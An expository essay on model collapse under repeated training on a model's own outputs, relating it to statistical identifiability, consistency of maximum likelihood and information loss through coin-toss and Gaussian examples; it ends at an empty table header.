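# Identifiability and repeated training on a model's own outputs

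## What refitting a model on its own outputs means

A generative model is a probability distribution fitted to data and then used to draw new examples. Large language models and image generators such as Stable Diffusion both work this way, and their output now appears in the training data of later models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found images from several older generators in LAION-5B, a public image collection used to train Stable Diffusion.

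Some developers add such output on purpose. *Regurgitative Training* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of Apple, which acknowledged training its MM1 model on question-and-answer pairs from GPT-4 and Llama. The paper coined the name "regurgitative training" for fitting a new language model to data that came at least partly from itself or from other language models. The name suits any generative model. In the simplest case, a developer repeatedly refits a single model to its own output.

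Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the older term, "model collapse", in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), a revised version of which appeared in Nature as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They had first used "model dementia" but dropped it after readers objected that it trivialised a medical condition. The new term alludes to mode collapse, a known failure of one type of image generator, the generative adversarial network, which can end up producing only a few kinds of picture. Model collapse is a possible result of the practice of regurgitative training, not another name for it. Whether it occurs depends on the data, the fitting method and how collapse is defined.

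### Fitting a coin

A parametric family is a set of distributions, each labeled by a number θ, called the parameter. In a family of coins, for example, P_θ is the coin that lands heads with probability θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. Sampling from P_θ means tossing that coin. P* is the original distribution, which produced the real data, and θ* is its parameter. In this example, θ* is 0.3, but the person fitting the model doesn't know that.

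Ten tosses of the real coin give three heads. A coin with parameter θ produces that particular sequence with probability θ³(1 − θ)⁷, which is about 0.00098 for a fair coin and about 0.00222 for θ = 0.3. Maximum likelihood means choosing the θ that makes the observed data most probable. For k heads in n tosses, the probability is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The slope of its logarithm, k/θ − (n − k)/(1 − θ), is zero at θ = k/n, so the maximum likelihood estimate is the share of heads in the sample, here 0.3. This estimate matches θ* only by chance, since four heads would have given 0.4.

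Language models are fitted the same way on a much larger scale. The parameter θ is the full list of the network's weights, and P_θ assigns a text the product of the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Developers look for weights that make the training text probable, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes as maximum likelihood. No formula like k/n gives the weights of a network, so an optimiser searches for good ones step by step.

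### The loop and its data regimes

Regurgitative training repeatedly refits a model on its own outputs. Each cycle of fitting and sampling is called a generation, or round. The round number is t, and the last round is T.

1. Draw n samples from P*. Call them S₀, and set t = 0.
2. Fit: choose θₜ by maximum likelihood from the training data of round t. In round 0 these are S₀.
3. Sample: draw n new examples from the fitted model. Call them Sₜ₊₁.
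4. Put together the training data for the next round, raise t by one, and go back to step 2 until t = T.

Everything in dispute about the loop's long-run behaviour passes through step 4.

Under replacement, the next round trains only on Sₜ₊₁. In the coin example, three heads in ten tosses give θ₀ = 0.3. Ten tosses of the 0.3 coin might show two heads, so θ₁ = 0.2, and ten tosses of the 0.2 coin show no heads with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 11 percent. If that happens, θ₂ = 0 and the estimate stays at 0, since a coin that never lands heads cannot produce the heads needed to raise it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) models the number of heads in the next round as binomial, with n tosses and heads probability θₜ, and every run of this process eventually ends at 0 or 1.

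Under accumulation, round t trains on every batch from S₀ through Sₜ. The ten original tosses therefore stay in the training set, but with equal batches their share shrinks to 1/(t + 1), which is a tenth by round 9.

In fresh mixing, a fraction r of each new batch consists of new real samples from P*, and the rest comes from the current model. Xie and Hu put a weight λ on the synthetic part, so their λ is 1 − r. Shumailov and colleagues use a more general formula with three weights, one each for the original distribution, the previous round's data and the new model.

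Alemohammad and colleagues distinguish a "synthetic augmentation loop", which reuses one fixed real dataset in every round, from a "fresh data loop", which draws a new one each time. If the fixed dataset is ten coin tosses with three heads, reusing it adds no information about the coin, whereas new tosses can correct the estimate. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) divides the process more finely into four "data cycles", from fully synthetic to expanding, with fresh data optional. In practice, developers may train on a subsample of everything accumulated so far, and the synthetic data may come from other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this last case as a network of models that train on one another's outputs.

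Replacement is the least realistic of these regimes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Researchers still study replacement because it is the worst case and because anything that goes wrong with the coin under it comes from refitting alone.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues, in the 2024 version, trace the damage to three errors that compound over the generations.

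Statistical approximation error, which the paper calls the primary source of error, comes from finite samples. It shrinks as the number of samples grows but is never quite zero. In the 2023 version of the paper, ten million samples from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 gave an estimated mean of about 0.00025. One such error is harmless, but the next model trains on samples from the slightly wrong curve and adds another error, and under replacement nothing pulls the estimates back toward the original curve.

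Functional expressivity error arises when the family does not contain P*. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to data from a two-peaked mixture of Gaussians has only one peak, no matter how many samples there are. Without other sources of error, this error enters only at the first fit. The first fitted model belongs to the family, so every later fit with unlimited data and a faultless method returns the same distribution.

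Functional approximation error comes from the fitting procedure, for instance from bias in the optimiser or the choice of objective. It would remain even with infinite data and a family that can represent the true distribution. Unlike the misfit from a wrong family, it can add new error in every round. For example, if a method always estimates a coin's probability of heads at 99 percent of its true value, a probability of 0.3 falls to about 0.11 after a hundred rounds, even with unlimited tosses in each round.

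The 2023 version listed only two sources, and it used the phrase "functional approximation error" for what the 2024 version calls expressivity error. It also held that without sampling error the process would stop after the first generation. The biased coin-fitter is a counterexample to that, so the third source is more than a refinement of the list. (Rounding in computer arithmetic adds a further error, usually a small one.)

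The coin under maximum likelihood has only the first of these problems. Its family contains every possible coin, and k/n is the exact maximum.

### What counts as collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define collapse in words, as a two-stage process. Early on, the model loses the improbable events in the tails of P*. Later it converges to a distribution that looks little like P* and often has much less variance. Other authors define collapse using quantities they can compute, but they have chosen different ones. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and counted eight definitions, some of which conflict.

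Several of the eight definitions of collapse use expected error, the round-t model's error on real data averaged over the randomness in sampling. They differ on how much error counts as collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) use the word only for error that grows without bound. Alemohammad and colleagues use the term "Model Autophagy Disorder" (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease, whenever the expected distance from P* grows with t. Wu and colleagues compare the model with one trained on equally many real samples, and define collapse as an error far above that model's.

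Collapse can also mean vanishing variance, in which the samples become more alike until the model produces a single outcome. Losing the tails is milder: rare events disappear while common ones keep roughly their shares. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies scaling laws, the curves that show how a model's error falls as developers add data and parameters. On this reading, collapse occurs if synthetic data flatten the curve, even when the newest model is better than the one before it.

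These definitions disagree even for the coin. Under replacement, every run ends at 0 or 1, so the variance vanishes and the model can no longer produce one face of the coin. The expected squared error of θ, however, levels off at θ*(1 − θ*), or 0.21 for the 0.3 coin, because a run that starts from real tosses ends at 1 with probability θ* and at 0 otherwise. This is therefore not collapse under a definition that requires unbounded squared error. Yet the same runs have infinite error under log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each real toss. For example, a model stuck at 0 gives heads probability zero, but the real coin still lands heads sometimes.

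Linear regression comes apart in the opposite direction. In the loop that Schaeffer and colleagues use as their case study, the labels are a linear function of fixed inputs plus noise of a fixed size. Each round estimates the slope coefficients by least squares and then generates new labels by adding noise of that same size. Nobody re-estimates the noise, so the spread cannot shrink. The coefficients can still wander. Under replacement their expected error grows without limit; under accumulation it climbs towards π²/6, about 1.64, times the error of the first model. Whether this loop collapses depends on the definition:

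| Definition of collapse | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in expected error | yes | no |
| Any rise in expected error | yes | yes |
| Expected error grows without bound | yes | no |
| Variance vanishes | no | no |
| Scaling law changes | yes | yes |
| Modes (separate clusters of the data) vanish or merge | no | no |
| Tails disappear | no | no |
| Model produces data that P* never would | no | no |

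For this reason, two research groups have interpreted the same graph in opposite ways, though neither disputes the numbers. Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces together with images from earlier generations of the model. The distance between generated and real images, on a standard measure, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group emphasized the rise and held that keeping the real photographs only delayed the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues focused on the plateau and concluded that accumulating data avoids collapse altogether.

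Choosing a single definition would be a mistake, because one that suits some people may entirely miss the problem others face. A company that runs a search engine has most to fear from invented facts, while a speaker of a minority dialect has most to fear from the loss of the distribution's tails. Readers can check which quantity a given theorem or experiment concerns.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by a probability rather than an average over many runs, because a developer trains only one sequence of models. Under this definition, a model collapses if the probability that its last parameter lies at least some fixed distance from θ* tends to 1 as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and then the sample size does. The order matters because the coin's estimate converges to θ* if the sample size grows while the number of rounds stays fixed, but ends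 up away from θ* at every sample size if the number of rounds goes to infinity first.

That definition also measures distance between parameters. For a coin, this works as well as measuring distance between distributions, but for a neural network it doesn't, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights without changing the output. The network's parameters could therefore be far from θ* even when it produces P* exactly.

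The coin model is identifiable, meaning that different values of θ give different distributions, so unlimited tosses of any one coin would determine its θ. Replacement still ruins the estimate of θ when each round has a limited number of tosses. With unlimited tosses in each round, the loop would preserve θ forever, but the permuted network suggests that a loop might also preserve a distribution whose parameters no amount of data could determine. These cases raise the question of whether identifiability helps.

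## What identifiability is, and how it differs from consistency

A model family is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions, as they do for the coin. The map from θ to P_θ is then one-to-one, so anyone who knew the distribution exactly could work out the parameter. If a family is not identifiable, at least two parameters give the same distribution. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, call such parameters "observationally equivalent".

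The definition does not involve a sample size or a fitting method. It assumes data so abundant that the distributions "may be regarded as known", as the encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability* puts it, though in practice they rarely are.

A Gaussian with unknown mean and variance is identifiable, because the curve's centre gives the mean and its width gives the variance. Suppose instead that a family has parameters a and b, and every observation is Gaussian with mean a + b and variance 1. The pair a = 1, b = 2 and the pair a = −997, b = 1000 both give a curve centred at 3, so no estimator can tell them apart, however much data it has. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so an estimate of a that converged to 1 in the first case would also converge to 1 in the second, where a is −997. The sum a + b is still identifiable, because all observationally equivalent pairs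 share it. In a similar example from Dufour and Hsiao, only the difference of two parameters affects the data, and an outside assumption (say, that one is three times the other) is enough to determine both.

### Local identifiability and the Fisher matrix

A parameter value is locally identifiable if no other value close to it gives the same distribution. For example, if the data are Gaussian with mean θ² and variance 1, then θ = 2 is locally identifiable, because the only other value that gives the same distribution is θ = −2, which is not close to 2.

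The usual test for local identifiability uses the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, differentiate log p_θ(x) with respect to each parameter, multiply the derivatives in pairs, and average over x drawn from P_θ:

I(θ) = E[∇log p_θ(X) ∇log p_θ(X)ᵀ]

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, it is a single number, 1/(θ(1 − θ)), or about 4.8 at θ = 0.3. In the a + b family, the derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to a and b are both x − a − b, so all four entries of the matrix equal 1. The matrix has no inverse because raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the distribution unchanged.

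Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under weak regularity conditions a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when the Fisher information matrix is invertible. One of these conditions is that the matrix has the same rank at all nearby parameters. Without it, an invertible matrix still guarantees local identifiability, but a singular matrix doesn't always rule it out. For example, a Gaussian with mean θ³ and variance 1 is identifiable everywhere, because every real number has only one real cube root, yet its Fisher information is 9θ⁴, which is zero at θ = 0.

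The same matrix determines how accurate an estimate is. The article *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* in the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences (2006) gives the large-sample covariance of the error as I(θ*)⁻¹/n, under smoothness conditions that go back to Harald Cramér. For ten tosses of the 0.3 coin, the variance is 0.021 and the typical error is about 0.14. If the matrix is invertible but nearly singular, some combination of parameters has an enormous variance. Dufour and Hsiao call this weak identification and warn that its practical consequences are much the same as having no identification.

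### Identifiability up to relabelling

Redner and Walker (1984), in *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm*, give the example of halibut of a given age, whose lengths closely follow a mixture of two Gaussians, one for males and one for females. Determining a halibut's sex is expensive, so most of the measurements don't record it. Swapping the two components, along with their weights, leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged, so the list of parameters is not identifiable in the strict sense.

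In such cases the distribution determines an equivalence class of parameters, the set of all parameters that produce it. For the halibut, the class has two members that differ only in the order of the components, provided that both components have positive weight and are not identical. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that any finite mixture of Gaussians determines its components and their weights. In the a + b family, by contrast, each class is an entire line.

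Some mixtures have worse ambiguities than relabelling. Yakowitz (1969), in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, names the binomial and uniform families as ones whose mixtures are not identifiable. For example, suppose someone picks at random before every toss between two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with a 0.4 chance. The results look exactly like tosses of a single coin with a 0.3 chance of heads, and so would the results from a 0.1 coin and a 0.5 coin. Carreira-Perpiñán and Renals, in *Practical Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Multivariate Bernoulli Distributions*, studied mixtures of this kind for several coins at once and found that estimation can still give meaningful results.

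### When close distributions have distant parameters

Plain identifiability rules out two parameters with exactly the same distribution, but allows distant parameters whose distributions are almost the same. A stronger form rules those out too, by requiring that for any tolerance ε there is a δ such that every θ whose distribution lies within δ of P* is within ε of θ*. This means the map from distributions back to parameters is continuous at P*. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) defines this property for regression functions as "strong identifiability" and points out that neural networks generally lack it.

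The blog post *A Nice Example of an Inconsistent MLE* (2025) constructs a family that is identifiable only in the plain sense. For θ between −1 and 1, the data are Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1. For θ below −2 or above 2, they are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1/θ. θ takes no other values. Each value of θ gives a different distribution, and the Fisher information at θ = 0 is 1, so the family also passes the local test. But θ = 1000 gives a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.001, which is almost indistinguishable from the one at θ = 0.

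Suppose that θ* = 0. Maximum likelihood then chooses between two candidates: the sample mean, which is close to 0, and 1/(s² − 1), where s² is the average of the squared observations. Because s² approaches 1 as the sample grows, the second candidate diverges towards plus or minus infinity. In large samples, maximum likelihood selects each candidate about half the time. When it selects the second with 10,000 observations, the estimate of θ is on the order of 100 in absolute value, and more data would make the error larger. The fitted distribution still converges to the true one in both cases. With the second candidate, it is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s², which approaches the true variance of 1.

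### Wald's theorem

An estimator is consistent in n if its error goes to zero as the number of samples, n, grows. Consistency depends on the estimator as well as the family of distributions. In 1949 Abraham Wald gave conditions under which maximum likelihood is consistent, and his proof shows the role of identifiability.

The central quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average amount of log-likelihood per observation that P_θ loses to the true distribution, on data drawn from the truth:

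K(P*, P_θ) = E[log p*(X) − log p_θ(X)]

Between the 0.3 coin and a fair coin, it is 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.5), or about 0.082. Ten tosses with three heads therefore favour the 0.3 coin by a factor of e^0.82, or about 2.3, the ratio of the two probabilities computed earlier for that sequence (0.00222 and 0.00098). A thousand tosses with 300 heads favour it by a factor of more than 10³⁵.

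For any family, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the family is identifiable, only θ* has the distribution P*, so the divergence is zero at θ* and positive at every other parameter.

Wellner (2001), in *Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, states the theorem with its full conditions. Besides identifiability, and a technical condition on measurability, they are:

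- The parameter set is compact. For lists of real numbers this means closed and bounded, as with the coin's interval from 0 to 1.
- The density at each x may jump up at a parameter value but not down, compared with its values nearby.
- The log-likelihood ratio log p_θ(x) − log p*(x) stays below some function F(x), the same for all θ, whose average under P* is finite.

Under these conditions the maximum likelihood estimate converges to θ* with probability 1.

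The proof scores each θ by its average log-likelihood ratio against θ* on the sample. The parameter θ* scores exactly zero, so the estimate, which has the highest score, scores at least zero. For any small distance ρ > 0, the law of large numbers implies that the score of each θ at least ρ from θ* tends to −K(P*, P_θ), which is negative by identifiability. Compactness and the other conditions give a single δ < 0 such that, once the sample is large enough, all of these parameters score below δ/2. The estimate must therefore lie within ρ of θ*.

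The last step is trivial when there are finitely many candidate parameters, and identifiability alone then makes maximum likelihood consistent for independent samples. If there are infinitely many, each wrong parameter eventually has a lower likelihood than θ*, but at any given sample size some other wrong parameter may still have a higher one. Wald's remaining conditions prevent this. They are sufficient but not necessary, since maximum likelihood is consistent for the Gaussian with unrestricted mean and variance even though its parameter space is not compact.

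### Identifiable families in which maximum likelihood fails

In the Gaussian example with the diverging parameter, the fitted distribution still converged. Bahadur (1958), in *Examples of inconsistency of maximum likelihood estimates*, found families for which even the fitted distribution does not converge to the true one, and remarked that it had converged in previously published failures.

Le Cam's *Maximum Likelihood* (1990) works through a modified version. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into infinitely many pieces that get closer and closer to 0. The distribution p_k has a constant density c, say 0.9, everywhere except on the k-th piece, where its density is h(x) = exp(1/x²), which grows without bound near 0. The width of each piece is chosen so that the total probability is 1. Each p_k has its spike in a different place, so knowing the distribution is enough to identify k.

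Suppose that the data come from p₁. Among n observations, the smallest is typically around 1/n. Some other p_k has its spike on the piece that contains this observation, and there the logarithm of h is about n². Switching from p₁ to that p_k lowers the log-likelihood of the observations in the first piece, but only by an amount proportional to n, so the gain from the smallest observation exceeds the loss from all the others. As n grows, the smallest observation moves closer to 0, and the estimate of k goes to infinity with probability 1. The fitted distribution also gets worse, because about a tenth of its probability sits on an ever thinner piece near 0 when it should be on the first piece.

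The data themselves are not to blame. Le Cam shows that one can record only which piece each observation falls in, take the observed frequencies, and choose the member of the family nearest to them. This method finds the right k in all sufficiently large samples. Stranger still, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1000 to every observation makes maximum likelihood consistent again, because the noise blurs the spikes. (Dufour and Hsiao mention rarer, "pathological" identified models for which no consistent estimator exists at all.)

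The strong form of identifiability does not exclude such behaviour, as an example that Thomas Ferguson published in 1982 shows. In Le Cam's description of it, θ lies between 0 and 1, and the data lie between −1 and 1. With probability θ an observation comes from the uniform distribution, and otherwise from a triangular peak centred at θ. The peak narrows extremely fast as θ approaches 1. The density at the left edge, x = −1, equals θ/2, so the distribution determines θ. Because the parameter set is compact and the distribution changes continuously with θ, this identifiable family also satisfies the strong form. Yet the estimate drifts to 1 whatever the true θ, because near 1 there is always a peak so narrow and tall that a few observations are enough to make the likelihood highest there. Of Wald's conditions, only the bound on the likelihood ratio fails.

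Maximum likelihood can fail for related reasons in more ordinary models. In Teicher's mixtures of Gaussians, with means and variances both free, the likelihood goes to infinity if one component is centered exactly on a data point and its variance shrinks to 0, so no maximum exists. In an example from Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, each pair of measurements has its own unknown mean, and all pairs share one variance. The maximum likelihood estimate of that variance converges to half the true value as the number of pairs grows, because each new pair adds a parameter to estimate. If a developer repeatedly refitted this model to new pairs drawn from its own fitted means and variance, the variance would halve again in every round, even with unlimited pairs.

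### Recovering the distribution without the parameter

Identifiability is not necessary for recovering the distribution, either. In the a + b family, any pair whose sum equals the sample mean maximises the likelihood. An optimiser might return a = 1 on one run and a = −997 on another, but the fitted distribution is the same both times, and it converges to P* as n grows.

Redner (1981), in *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions*, extended Wald's theorem to nonidentifiable families and applied it to mixtures and to clustering with an unknown number of clusters. Redner uses a quotient, which treats all parameters with the same distribution as a single point. Wald's argument then works if one sets aside a neighbourhood of the whole class of parameters that give P*, rather than a small ball around θ*. The divergence is still positive outside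 this neighbourhood, so under the remaining conditions the estimate must end up close to the class, though it may keep moving within the class forever. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, assume in their analysis of repeated training that different parameters give different distributions, and point to Redner's quotient as a way to satisfy that assumption.

The quotient cannot restore the meaning of individual parameters. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, consider a flexible mixture model for data with two well-separated clusters. At one maximum of the likelihood, each component matches one cluster. At another, both components are identical and each reproduces the whole data distribution. The second solution would be useless to a biologist who wanted to use the components to sort halibut by sex. The two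 solutions are interchangeable for someone who only draws samples from the model, and a successor trained on those samples would get no information about which solution had produced them.

### The distribution behind the data at hand

All of these results concern the distribution that produced the training data. In the first fit, that distribution is P*. Under replacement, the data for round t come from the model of round t − 1, so unlimited data would reveal the parameter θₜ₋₁. If the real coin has θ* = 0.3 and the current model has θ = 0.2, a million tosses of the model will give an estimate very close to 0.2. Wald's theorem still holds in that round, with θₜ₋₁ as the true parameter.

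When a round's training data combine real and synthetic samples, or samples from several rounds, they follow a mixture of distributions. A mixture of coin-flip distributions is still a coin-flip distribution, but a mixture of two different Gaussians is not Gaussian. When the mixture is outside the model family, unlimited data would identify the mixture, but maximum likelihood can at best approach the member of the family with the smallest divergence from it. The parameter of that member is called the pseudo-true parameter.

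With unlimited data in every round, replacement would preserve the coin's θ. By Redner's argument, a consistent fit would also preserve the distribution P*, even in families that are not identifiable. With finite samples, consistency in n doesn't determine how the errors add up over the rounds. Barzilai and Shamir construct families in which maximum likelihood is consistent on real data, but the loop collapses even though it keeps the original data.

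In one sense, θ* remains identifiable throughout. Runs of the coin loop under replacement end at 1 with probability θ* and at 0 otherwise, so the distribution of outcomes over many runs still determines θ*. But a developer with a single run has only one draw from that distribution. If that run ends at 0, the result is a coin that always lands tails, which is compatible with every θ* below 1.

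## Training only on the last model's outputs

If each round uses unlimited output from the last model, replacing the data adds no further error after the first fit. When the family is identifiable, the divergence K(P_θ, P_φ) from the current model P_θ is zero only at φ = θ, so exact maximum likelihood returns θ in this and every later round.

The argument holds for any θ in the family, not only θ*, so every parameter is a fixed point of the loop, meaning that refitting leaves it unchanged. If the first ten tosses of the 0.3 coin show four heads, then θ₀ = 0.4, and with unlimited tosses from each fitted model after that, the estimate stays at 0.4 forever. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. A successor trained only to match its predecessor can at best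 reproduce it, and if sampling noise makes the two differ, nothing in the training makes that difference an improvement.

Refitting to the last model's outputs does not shrink an error in θ₀, because nothing pulls the estimate toward the true value. An error of 0.1 is still 0.1 a thousand rounds later. Other repeated calculations often do remove errors. In Newton's method for square roots, for example, each repetition brings a rough guess closer to the true root, because the root attracts nearby values.

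Identifiability keeps the parameter at its value from the first fit, whether or not that value is correct. In non-identifiable families, the distribution still stays fixed, even if the parameter changes.

The fixed points of simple language models can be listed completely. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies n-gram models, which predict each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it. For texts written in two symbols, 0 and 1, and a model that uses the two preceding symbols, six endlessly repeating texts are fixed points, with the repeating units 0, 1, 01, 001, 011 and 0011. Every weighted mixture of their three-symbol statistics is also a fixed point, and these mixtures form a four-dimensional set. With s symbols the dimension is sⁿ⁻¹(s − 1), which is about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the same two-token context. This larger set contains both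 the three-token statistics of English and those of a text that repeats a single word forever, so refitting preserves either one.

### The chain from θ* to the latest batch

With only n samples per round, the fitted parameter moves each time. The loop then forms a chain:

θ* → S₀ → θ₀ → S₁ → θ₁ → S₂ → …

Each item depends only on the one before it and on new randomness, so the sequence is a Markov chain. Someone who already knows θ₀ can learn nothing more about θ* from S₁, because the model with parameter θ₀ would have produced S₁ in the same way whatever θ* had been.

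Information theory limits what can travel along such a chain. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. (To apply it here, treat θ* as random, as if someone had picked the original coin from a bag of assorted coins.) The data-processing inequality states that if X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which splits the information that Y and Z jointly hold about X in two ways:

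I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is zero, since Z adds no information about X once Y is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y). In the loop, therefore, θₜ₊₁ never holds more information about θ* than θₜ did.

A version for Fisher information doesn't need the bag of coins and works with one fixed θ*. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) uses it to show that no number of synthetic samples can contain more information about θ* than the generator's training set. The paper compares sampling from a generator to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. Synthetic data can still improve an estimate, the paper notes, but the gain then comes from bias. For example, if the truth is smooth, a generator that smooths rough data may get closer to it because the generator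 assumes smoothness.

The inequality sets an upper limit on the information retained but doesn't determine how fast it is lost. With unlimited samples, the information stays the same from round to round. Li and colleagues argue that finite samples and imperfect optimisation make it strictly decrease in practice, and they call collapse the predicted outcome of a closed loop. As an illustration, they trained a language model to judge whether replies met certain criteria, without giving it the criteria, then retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer replies in every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies had not changed. The inequality is compatible with this result, but it would be equally compatible with a judge that grew more lenient or barely changed. How far and how fast a loop drifts depends on the particular family and estimator.

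### A Gaussian with unknown mean

Let the data be Gaussian with unknown mean θ* and known variance 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is the sample mean, so each fit adds an independent error with variance 1/n to the previous estimate. After T fits, counting the one on real data (rounds 0 to T − 1), the errors add up to

E[(θ − θ*)²] = T/n.

With n = 100, the first fit is typically off by 0.1. After 100 fits, the typical error is 1, as large as the spread of the data.

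In this example, the loss of information can be calculated exactly. A hundred real samples have a Fisher information of 100 about θ*. The training data for the T-th fit have a Fisher information of n/T, where n is the number of samples in each batch, so the hundred samples used for the tenth fit contain only as much information about θ* as ten real samples.

Some runs nevertheless improve by luck. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* derives the probability that the model after T fits is closer to θ* than the first model was. With equal batches, this probability is about 35 percent for the second fit and 19 percent for the tenth, regardless of n. Even with larger synthetic batches, it stays below one half. These improvements don't contradict the data-processing inequality, because a developer who sees only the models cannot tell the lucky runs from the others.

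The same random walk occurs in larger models. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) analyses repeated linear regression with new random inputs in each round. With d coefficients, m examples per round and noise of variance 1, the expected prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise grows by d/(m − d − 1) each round. For ten coefficients and 111 examples, that is 0.1 per round, so after ten rounds this excess error equals the variance of the noise in the labels. Ott also proves that with three or more coefficients, almost every run eventually leaves any bounded region around the true coefficients for good. With one or two coefficients, the walk keeps returning near its starting point but doesn't stay there.

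For other regular families, the large-sample theory of maximum likelihood gives an approximate version of this result. Each fit adds an error with covariance of about I(θ)⁻¹/n, so the total error after T fits has covariance of about T·I(θ*)⁻¹/n, as long as the estimate stays close to θ*. If the Fisher matrix is nearly singular in some direction, the variance of the estimate grows quickly in that direction. In the earlier family with mean a + b, which is not identifiable, the variance of the estimated sum grows as T/n, exactly as in the identifiable family parameterized by the mean alone.

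### A Gaussian with unknown variance

Now suppose that the mean is known and the variance σ² is not. The estimate is the average squared distance of the samples from the mean. Each fit therefore multiplies the current variance by a random factor, χ²ₙ/n, where χ²ₙ stands for the sum of n squared draws from a standard Gaussian. The factor averages exactly 1, and its square averages 1 + 2/n. After T fits, the variance still averages σ² over many runs, but the average of its square is (1 + 2/n)ᵀσ⁴. Subtracting σ⁴ gives the expected squared error:

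E[(σ²_T − σ²)²] = [(1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1] σ⁴

This grows exponentially in T. Yet in a typical run the variance shrinks towards zero, because the factors multiply, and a product of random factors that average 1 tends to shrink. For example, if a sum of money repeatedly gains or loses half its value with equal chances, its average never changes. But one gain and one loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so someone with equally many gains and losses ends up nearly broke, while a few people with long winning streaks hold almost all the money.

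Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Ott shows that the logarithm of each factor has a mean below −1/n. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the variance falls by about T/n over T fits, so the typical variance is close to σ² exp(−T/n).

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports a simulation of 10,000 runs with n = 100 and σ² = 1. After 500 fits, the variance had fallen below 0.05 in more than 70 percent of runs. In the most extreme run it exceeded 10,000, and the average squared error over all runs exceeded 12,000. That run alone accounts for most of the average, since it contributed more than 10,000²/10,000 = 10,000. The exact formula gives an expected squared error of about 20,000, so even 10,000 runs included too few of the rare cases in which the variance becomes very large.

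For a Gaussian whose mean is also unknown, Suresh and colleagues prove that after k rounds the standard deviation exceeds ε with probability at most (σ₀/ε) exp(−k/(4n − 1)), where σ₀ is the estimate from the original data. So for n = 100, at least 95 percent of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation by about round 2,100. Based on the logarithm argument, the median run probably loses that much after about 460 rounds. Both times are proportional to n.

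The variance goes to zero in almost every run whether its estimate divides by n − 1 or by n, but the expected error grows exponentially only with n − 1. Suresh and colleagues divide by n − 1, the usual correction for an unknown mean, which removes the bias within each round. Strict maximum likelihood divides by n. The random factor then averages 1 − 1/n and its square averages 1 − 1/n², so the averages of the variance and of its square both decline over the rounds, and the expected squared error never exceeds 2σ⁴.

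As the variance shrinks, the mean's random steps also shrink, and the mean settles. Under strict maximum likelihood, the mean's variance across runs approaches σ². The loop therefore ends with a model that always produces the same number. Across runs, that number has the same mean and variance as a single draw from P*.

### The coin and the vocabulary

The coin loop ends in a similar way. The estimate k/n is unbiased, so the average of θ over many runs stays at θ*. From any θ, the next batch is all heads or all tails with probability at least 2¹⁻ⁿ. This bound is tiny for large n but still positive, so every run eventually gets stuck at 0 or 1. Since the average is still θ*, a share θ* of the runs must be stuck at 1.

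The speed follows from one more calculation. Each fit multiplies the average of θ(1 − θ), the variance of a single toss, by 1 − 1/n. After T fits, the expected squared error of θ is therefore

θ*(1 − θ*)[1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵀ].

For ten tosses of the 0.3 coin, this reaches 0.137 after ten fits, about two thirds of its limit of 0.21.

Here are all three examples with n = 100, an original variance of 1 for both Gaussians, and θ* = 0.3 for the coin:

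| Number of fits | Gaussian mean, expected squared error | Gaussian variance, expected squared error | Gaussian variance, typical value | Coin, expected squared error |
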